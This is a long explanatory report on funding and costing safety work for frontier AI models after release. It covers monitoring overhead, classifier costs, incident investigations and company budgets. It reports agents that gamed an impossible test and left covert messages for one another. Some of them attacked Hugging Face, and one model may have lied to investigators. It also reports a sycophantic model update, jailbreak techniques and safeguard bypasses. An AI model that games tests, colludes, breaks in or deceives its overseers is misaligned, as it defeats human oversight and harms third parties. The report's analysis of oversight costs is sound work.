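# Funding safety work after a frontier AI model is released

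## What safety work remains after a model is released?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Definitions differ on whether a model must be potentially dangerous to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) doesn't include danger in its definition and describes general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to AI incidents, uses an older definition that covers only models with a real chance of having abilities that could severely threaten public safety. The broader definition is more useful for discussing funding, because a developer has to monitor a model before anyone knows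 how dangerous it is.

Release, which many authors call deployment, is the point at which people outside the developer can use a model. It need not happen all at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 9, 2026 the developer released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Some developers go further and publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. These are usually called open-weight models. Their developers cannot monitor or recall the copies that other people run.

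Before releasing a model, developers test its abilities, behaviour and safeguards (pre-release evaluation). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's routine at the time: standard sets of test questions, long hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests on subjects such as suicide, and a trial with a small number of users. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checked for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find failures (red teaming). Such tests can stop a launch. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because of safety concerns.

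Once a model is released, two further kinds of work begin. Post-release monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how the model behaves, how people use it and what harm it causes. Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and correcting a harmful event or a near miss. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report from the US standards agency NIST, surveys the state of monitoring. It reviews 87 papers and draws on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

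| Category | Question | An obstacle that Rao and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Users ignore feedback requests, or only the unhappy ones reply |
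| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Nobody can easily follow what happens to open-weight models downstream |

Other obstacles affect all six. Participants complained that there are no trusted standards for monitoring, that companies have little reason to share what they learn, and that the technology changes faster than the methods for monitoring it. They also cited shortages of money, computing power and trained staff. These complaints are evidence of what practitioners find hard, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often each obstacle causes a failure.

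### The recurring tasks

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their incident response scheme from cybersecurity. Its four steps are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. During preparation, the developer works out which harms to look for, sets thresholds that trigger a response, and decides who has the authority to restrict a model or shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the job to a security operations centre, the kind of team that many large companies keep on duty around the clock to watch for intrusions. Such a team costs money even when there are no incidents.

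The day-to-day work is monitoring use of the model for abuse and misbehaviour. A developer that hosts its own model can check requests and answers. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag or block suspicious traffic during a conversation, do much of this checking. Human analysts then review the alerts to separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events, such as an authorised security test. Abuse gets through if the thresholds are too loose, but overly tight thresholds produce so many alerts that analysts stop paying attention to them.

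Even a diligent developer can see only part of what it needs to know about a released model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information by who holds it. Model integration and usage information covers which businesses build on a model and in which industries, and the company that hosts the model usually has it. Application usage information covers what people do inside a particular product, and the product's maker usually has it. Impact and incident information covers what happens to people afterwards, and has to come from incident reports, surveys or economic statistics. In the paper's example, recruiters use AI to screen applications. The host may be able to tell that many firms use its model for this, but it does not have the records of who gets interviews, which would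 show whether the model marks applicants down because of their names. Stein and colleagues therefore want the three kinds linked, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

Released models also need re-testing, because developers keep updating them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each update involved new training and could combine many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. In principle, each update needs a new round of evaluation.

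Reports from users, journalists, academic researchers and public databases of AI incidents catch some of what internal monitoring misses. In 2026, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. However, workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and that which incidents people hear about depends heavily on press coverage. The public databases also use different criteria, so their counts are hard to add together.

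Someone then has to investigate a report by reproducing the problem, finding its cause and judging how bad it is, which can be slow. When Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the US government and others. It also tried the reported tasks on at least eight other models, including five of its own earlier ones, and concluded that Fable 5 had not provided anything people could not get elsewhere.

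If the problem is real, the developer has several ways to correct it short of withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues group them into five:

- restricting particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering outputs
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down

Shutting down a model was fairly easy when few people depended on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Shutdown is harder once hospitals or energy companies have built a model into their work, and a company that pulls its product may lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. Developers are therefore advised to agree on a fallback with such customers in advance, which could be an older model, conventional software or human staff. All of this assumes that the developer still controls access,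 so most of the listed measures don't work for open-weight models.

The last task is to notify customers whose service has changed, other developers whose models may share the flaw, and public authorities, as some laws now require. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic committed to notifying the US government of significant bypasses and sharing its new safeguards for independent testing. It also said it was creating a team to monitor, at all hours, the main channels for reporting bypasses.

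### Why testing before release cannot replace this work

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had done well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update.

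OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, staff who had been monitoring early use and reading feedback could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. When OpenAI later looked for causes, it pointed to several training changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One was a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

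This is partly an argument for better tests. OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release checks and said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions. But the company learned how much the missing test mattered from people using the product. It also reported learning that people had begun turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. An evaluation written in 2024 would have had little reason to focus on that use.

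A system can also go wrong while the model inside it stays exactly the same. In the spring of 2026 programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default for how long the model reasons before it answers.
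- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model lost track of why it had done things.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of the model's replies.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. The line in the system prompt passed several weeks of internal testing before staff ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. By April 20 Anthropic had undone all three changes, and it said users' reports had made the fixes possible.

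This was more a failure of quality than of safety, although Fortune (2026) reported that security professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code. It matters because safeguards can fail in the same way. A developer can change a prompt, a default setting or a filter in an afternoon, and each change creates a combination that nobody tested before launch.

Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first month. The day after release, Anthropic reversed a policy that had covertly limited the model's use for AI research (Goldman, 2026). Two days later, the US government learned of the Amazon bypass and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99%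 of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests now went to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The "Fable 5" available in July was therefore a somewhat different system from the one Anthropic launched on June 9. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and its comparison with weaker models supports that, but the company still had to do the reviewing, retraining and re-testing.

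Outsiders also change what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's abilities depend on its context, including how people prompt it and which tools and other systems are connected to it. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical but plausible example in which a developer raises the number of requests a customer may make per hour. Hobbyists have already built programs that let the model pursue a goal step by step, but the old limit kept stopping them. The programs can now run without interruption, and people put them to uses that nobody had assessed, some of them hostile, even though the model itself has not changed since it passed its tests. Better prompting methods and new tools can have a similar effect months after release, and tests done before release cannot include tools that do not yet exist.

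Two more limits of testing before release are harder to fix through engineering. Rao and colleagues observe that some models can tell when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. Some harms also develop too slowly for any reasonable testing period to catch. If a whole industry comes to rely too heavily on one model, for example, the consequences may take years to appear.

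Pre-release evaluation is still worthwhile because it is the only check before the public is exposed to the model, and evidence from use improves the next round of tests. But an extra month of testing before launch would not have covered a prompt that Anthropic wrote in April or a tool that somebody else builds next year.

### How long the work lasts

Developers' schedules for retiring models give a rough idea of how long safety work continues after release. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 active models and two more that still worked but were due to be retired. Anthropic says it will not retire its newest models within a year of release. Many models last longer. Counting from the date in each model's name, Claude Opus 4.1 ran for 12 months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14, Claude Opus 3 for 22 and Claude Haiku 3 for 25.

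OpenAI's models stay available for similar or longer periods. GPT-5, from August 2025, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to shut down on January 14, 2027, after 29 months. In November 2026, customers could still use more than a dozen OpenAI language models with announced shutdown dates, in addition to its current models. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o.

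Faster releases mean that more models are in service at once. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and Anthropic has committed to keeping all three until at least June 2027. A bypass found in one of them may also work on the others and on the older models still in service. Monitoring work therefore probably grows with the number of versions as well as the number of users, although shared filters and tools must save some effort. Neither company's schedule shows how much staff time an older model receives.

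Developers' retirement dates also understate how long models stay in use. Amazon's cloud service and part of Google's set their own retirement dates for Claude models. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its official shutdown. Open-weight copies have no end date. Retirement does relieve the developer of a burden, though. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retires old models because keeping them public is costly and complex.

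### Who pays

Developers, donors and governments tend to pay for different kinds of safety work after a model is released. Developers pay to monitor, re-test and correct their own systems. When a developer hosts its model, nobody else could fully take over this work, because the developer has the logs and the controls. Foundations and individual donors can fund charities and research groups to do outside work, such as incident databases and independent studies of misuse. In 2024 Stein and colleagues judged that civil society was driving most of the public effort to monitor AI, with limited capacity and little access to company data. Governments fund work by their own agencies. For example, NIST's AI centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June correction, and the US Census Bureau surveys businesses on their use of AI. Stein and colleagues leave open who should pay for monitoring,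 but they caution that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless companies have a reason to want it done well.

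## What does this work cost?

No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on a model after release. The public record consists of a few percentages, the cost of one investigation and some descriptions of staffing.

Some costs grow with use, because the filters have to check every extra conversation and a human analyst handles some of those checks. Other costs come in bursts, when a developer re-tests an updated model or investigates an incident. The rest are more or less fixed, such as those for on-call staff, their tools, and the secure accounts that let outsiders examine a model. A budget set as a share of computing spending would therefore keep up with the cost of the filters, but it could easily fall short in the month of a serious incident.

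### Watching a model as it runs

Most of the published figures cover computing. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes some computing. A monitor is often another AI model, so it needs computing too. Monitoring overhead is the computing used to monitor a model, as a share of the computing being monitored.

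OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20%. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after a July incident in which its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The system works in stages so that the steps that use the most computing run only when needed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity on every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing the further a case goes. The investigators review the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of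 the system flagging a concern.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI doesn't break the 20% down by stage, but the detectors that run on every token probably account for very little of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a simple detector of this type needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. If OpenAI's detectors are similar, nearly all of the overhead comes from the investigators. It would then depend on how often the detectors trigger an inquiry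 and how long each inquiry takes, which would fit OpenAI's remark that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

The 20% figure covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations when the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. It also covers all use of Astra with tools, which was still unreleased at the time. It is not a figure for all customer traffic. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson described the cost as internal research that OpenAI would not pass on to customers, and that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing the system monitors.

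Nobody outside OpenAI can turn the percentage into dollars without knowing what share of the company's inference the system watches. If it watched a tenth, for example, the overhead would be 2% of the company's total inference. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) misreads the estimate as OpenAI spending 20% of its compute on watching its own systems. The estimate is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its compute to safety research.

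Still, the estimate is relevant to released models, because customers also give agents tools and leave them to work for hours. A developer that wanted to watch those sessions as closely would need similar monitoring systems.

### Filters on customer traffic

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about the cost of protecting a product. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples, which Anthropic generates from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The published versions screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that needed a lot of extra computing and an updated version that needed a moderate amount. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation required 23.7% more computing and raised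 refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

Testers then found ways past it, such as scattering a forbidden question through computer code or having the model use innocent code names for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that checks each answer together with the question. It roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50% more to run than the filters it replaced. Two rounds of engineering then reduced the cost.

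| System | Cost relative to the first generation, from Cunningham and colleagues | Implied overhead, if the first generation adds 23.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100% | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | about 36% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | about 6.6% |
| A detector inside the model, then a larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | about 0.8% |

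The last column is calculated from figures in two publications, so it is approximate. Anthropic itself estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

Most of the saving comes from not using the large classifier on everything. The average cost of an exchange is the cost of the first check, plus the cost of the second check multiplied by the share of exchanges passed on to it. With the large classifier's cost set at 1, the small classifier cost about 0.33 and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The small classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that because it read everything. The detector inside the model costs almost nothing because it reuses numbers the model already computes, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to about 0.055, the eightfold saving that Cunningham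 and colleagues report.

By the same arithmetic, the saving would probably be smaller where legitimate work often looks suspicious, because the cheap detector would pass more of it on. Cybersecurity is one example, since a request to attack a system can look much like a request to test its defences.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. They combined a detector with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Flash only for the cases where the detector was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. If checking every interaction with the full model would double the cost of the service, the combination would add about 2%.

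The monitor read only what users typed, though, not the model's answers. Detectors trained on short prompts also did badly on long ones, and training them on long prompts cost over ten times as much. The methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. Google has nevertheless deployed detectors of this kind.

OpenAI's figure for released products is much higher. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, this is up to about 19% of the compute used for everything else.

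OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and a relatively large amount of computing for this tool, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. The overhead may therefore be highest in the first weeks, but OpenAI gives no figure for a model that has been out for a year.

These percentages are for different jobs, so the gap between 1% and 20% does not show that one company is more efficient than another. Anthropic's low figure is for a filter on one group of subjects. Its engineers measured the filter's performance over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. OpenAI's August system has to follow long sessions in which an agent might do almost anything. The percentage also depends on the protected model, because the same classifier takes a larger share of computing when the model itself uses less.

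OpenAI's 20% may fall as Anthropic's 23.7% did, to 1% in less than a year. But an agent can do harm through thousands of actions that each look ordinary, and an investigator may need the whole record to recognise it. It seems reasonable to expect some savings without assuming a drop that large.

Human review is harder to price because none of these companies gives a figure for it. If a service handled 100 million exchanges a day, a filter with the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's final system would block 50,000 of them. Analysts spending two minutes on each would need about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts, every day. The filter can block requests without human review, but a company that wants to find repeat offenders or learn which harmless requests it is refusing has to read some of them. It could give more of the reading to automated investigators, which would shift the cost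 from salaries to computing.

### Staff on call and secure access

Staffing a desk at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness. OpenAI's system can page three teams. Keeping people on call at night costs less than having them at a desk, but each team still needs a rota of people who understand the systems well enough to decide within half an hour. OpenAI doesn't say how many people are involved or what they cost.

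Having people on call does not guarantee that they will act. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a security tool raised an alert on June 27 that something was scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents in a later run of the same test began breaking out onto the internet on July 8.

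Under the August rule, a run now stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false. This should make the response more reliable, but it also interrupts work. OpenAI also rebuilt much of the environment in which its agents run. It says this came at "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figure.

Outside evaluators bring fixed costs of their own. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models and relies on donors, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied:

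- the final model and a "railfree" version
- access to the model's raw reasoning
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk

Somebody at the developer has to prepare all this and control who can use it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve what it published.

The evaluator needs security as well. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, which let software use a model and charge the use to an account, and that in May others probed its systems for a way in. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* puts the March theft at $600,000. The attackers used the key for three weeks, and METR didn't notice because its own evaluations use so many tokens. This doesn't show what METR normally spends, but it suggests that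 serious testing is expensive, even for a nonprofit.

### An investigation with a price

Re-testing is the more routine of the costs that come in bursts, and developers rarely give a figure for it. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to attack Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier before the team reported on it. A substantial change to the safeguard would require repeating at least some of that work.

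The one good example for investigations is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

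OpenAI was testing all of these agents internally. It describes the main model as a research prototype that it did not intend to release. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, but OpenAI had turned off the model's usual cybersecurity filters for the test. The case therefore shows what an investigation can cost, but not what the failure of a released product would cost. Investigators might then also have to review private customer conversations, and the developer would have to notify customers.

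OpenAI invited in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment for the work.

The original plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and by the end of the visit had about 285. On a second two-day visit, in early August, they took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. For most messages about the attack, they didn't have the author's transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant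 activity.

OpenAI then compiled a much fuller set of transcripts, and the investigators came back for two more days in mid-August. This time they could trace nearly all the sampled messages, and they estimated their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. A report written after the two days originally planned would have missed most of what happened.

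Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, including tampering with records and trying to warn humans, and rated what it found from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents followed up on the results and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The work cost an average of about $300 per transcript.

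Wijk and colleagues think an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available without AI. They also found the AI analysts unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which Wijk described as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. One investigator half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators also could not rule out that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had lied to them.

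They also lacked the time to read much of what three of the twelve searches produced. They needed more people or more days to check what the AI had written, and more free credits would not have helped with that.

The $400,000 does not include the investigators' pay, the weeks of drafting and negotiation over redactions, or the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed. OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time and had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help. But the credits probably cost OpenAI less to provide than their face value.

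The scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the safeguards had been adequate. A full inquiry into causes would presumably have cost more.

The Next Web treats the $400,000 as a price for outside verification, and points out that the same company supplied the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of routine checks, because few incidents involve a thousand agents. The point about funding is stronger, because an evaluator that cannot afford $400,000 in computing depends on the company under investigation to provide it, even if the evaluator takes no fee.

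This cost could also recur. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Ten investigations a year at the same price would cost $4 million in credits alone.

### Three years of monitoring against one round of tests

Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $1 billion a year for three years on inference that it monitors, and that it spent $10 million on evaluations before release. The $10 million is invented because no public figure for this spending is available.

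| Monitoring overhead | Cost per year | Cost over three years | Compared with a one-off $10 million evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $60 million | 6 times as much |
| 20% | $200 million | $600 million | 60 times as much |

Many hosted models last less than three years, but even over two years the totals would be $40 million and $400 million. Over the full three years, monitoring would cost no more than the evaluation only if the overhead fell to about a third of 1%.

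The other costs matter more when monitoring is cheap. Ten investigations a year at $400,000 each and 20 on-call staff at an assumed $300,000 a year each would come to $30 million over three years. That is 5% of the monitoring bill at the higher overhead and half of it at the lower one. If a developer makes its filters very efficient, people will account for a growing share of the remaining cost, because salaries don't fall when computing gets cheaper.

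The monitoring bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens and the overhead, so it can grow even if computing keeps getting cheaper, as it may well do. If the price fell to a tenth while use grew twentyfold, the $1 billion would become $2 billion, and monitoring at 20% would cost $400 million a year instead of $200 million.

Growth on that scale is plausible where agents do the work. Gear Live (2026), reporting OpenAI's own numbers, says that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on tokens, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These are unusually heavy users with easy access to the models, so their spending isn't a good guide to what ordinary customers spend today, but it shows how much computing one person can use when agents work unattended. A developer can also decide to monitor more of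 its traffic, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, which raises the bill even if use and prices stay the same.

The total could still fall if monitoring becomes efficient quickly enough. Anthropic's final classifier used less than a twenty-eighth of the computing of its first generation, so spending on inference could have grown more than twentyfold without raising the monitoring bill. But these savings last only as long as the cheaper classifier keeps working. Anthropic had to accept a 50% increase in classifier costs when testers found ways around the original ones, and a new kind of attack could force it to spend more again.

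## Why do company budgets favour the launch?

Developers may well find money for safety more easily before a launch than in the years after it. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, because no developer appears to publish a safety budget that separates the two periods. The claim rests on an argument about incentives and on indirect evidence, though some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

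### What the companies disclose

The best chance of finding out how much Anthropic spends on safety came when it prepared to sell shares to the public, since a US company must first describe its finances and risks to investors. Reuters reviewed a draft of the prospectus in September 2026, and Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that it gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety, and that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

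Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26. The company spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. No figure for safety spending seems to have been reported from the public version either.

Anthropic has published estimates of how much of its computing goes to safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, it proposed that developers report how they allocate their computing, and gave a snapshot of its own. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety, as did about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic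 calls these estimates conservative. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that the company counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Some safety research also depends more on people than on computing.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it presumably leaves out the filters that run on customers' conversations. If so, it could double or halve without any change in how closely Anthropic monitors its released models. Outsiders also can't convert it to an exact dollar amount, because the $8.95 billion covers both research and serving customers. If all of that money had gone to research, 6% would be about $540 million for the half-year. The actual sum is probably lower.

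The only recent count of safety staff comes from outside the companies. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The estimate is rough because it includes temporary fellows and people who report flaws for rewards, but misses anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said it was too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic, where Glass.ai counted 119 people, said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

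Glass.ai did not ask whether these people worked on new models or old ones. Even a more careful count might not separate the two groups, because the same person may build a filter for a new model in May and investigate its alerts in July.

Companies could keep better records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing by type of work, with monitoring as a separate type. The log is meant mainly to verify a slowdown in AI development, but if it also recorded which model the monitoring covered, auditors could compare spending before and after release for the first time.

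### What a launch has that later work lacks

A launch has a date, so if a safety test is unfinished as that date approaches, somebody has to find the people and computing to finish it or take responsibility for going ahead without it. Safety staff can also influence the decision to launch. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A delayed model earns nothing from customers, so managers have good reason to pay for whatever would clear it for release.

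Developers usually publish a report with each major model, listing the tests they ran and the results, and outsiders read it closely for gaps. Someone who postpones re-testing a year-old model faces much less pressure, because no product release depends on the result and customers may never learn that the test was due.

Anthropic's record of changes to its own safety goals contains a small example. The company had set May 15, 2026 as the target for the first phase of a project called "Moonshot R&D". In early May it moved the target to September 30 because it wanted the resources for another safety goal that it thought would do more good. That may have been the right decision, and Anthropic disclosed and explained it. But the project slipped by four and a half months, and no launch had to wait for it. Much of the work on released models can also be delayed without holding up a launch.

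Safety work after the launch is starting to acquire deadlines too. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it disclosed six initial cases. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to have outside evaluators working inside the company report incidents. Staff who prepare a regular report can point to its deadline when they ask for money. But neither promise commits the company to a particular amount of monitoring, and a company that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report.

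Another constraint is the shortage of specialists who know how to attack a model's safeguards or judge whether it could help someone build a weapon. Every new model needs them. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni. When releases overlap, the launch team has no quiet period in which to go back to the previous model. Hiring would help, but new recruits need time to learn how a particular system fails, and the people best placed to teach them are busy with the launch.

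Computing has the same problem. A developer can almost always find another use for it, so extra computing for monitoring an older model has to come from something else the company values. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes what happened in August 2026 when OpenAI moved Astra, then unreleased, into more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. There is no sign that OpenAI gave the freed capacity to monitoring.

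In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra computing for safety must come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capability research delays new models and the improvements they would bring. Which loss is smaller depends on how much customers gain once the research is finished. In Gan's model, a regulator makes this choice to minimise the risk of catastrophe, within limits on lost service and delay. A company making the choice itself also has its revenue to consider, and Anthropic told investors that new models drive both usage and revenue.

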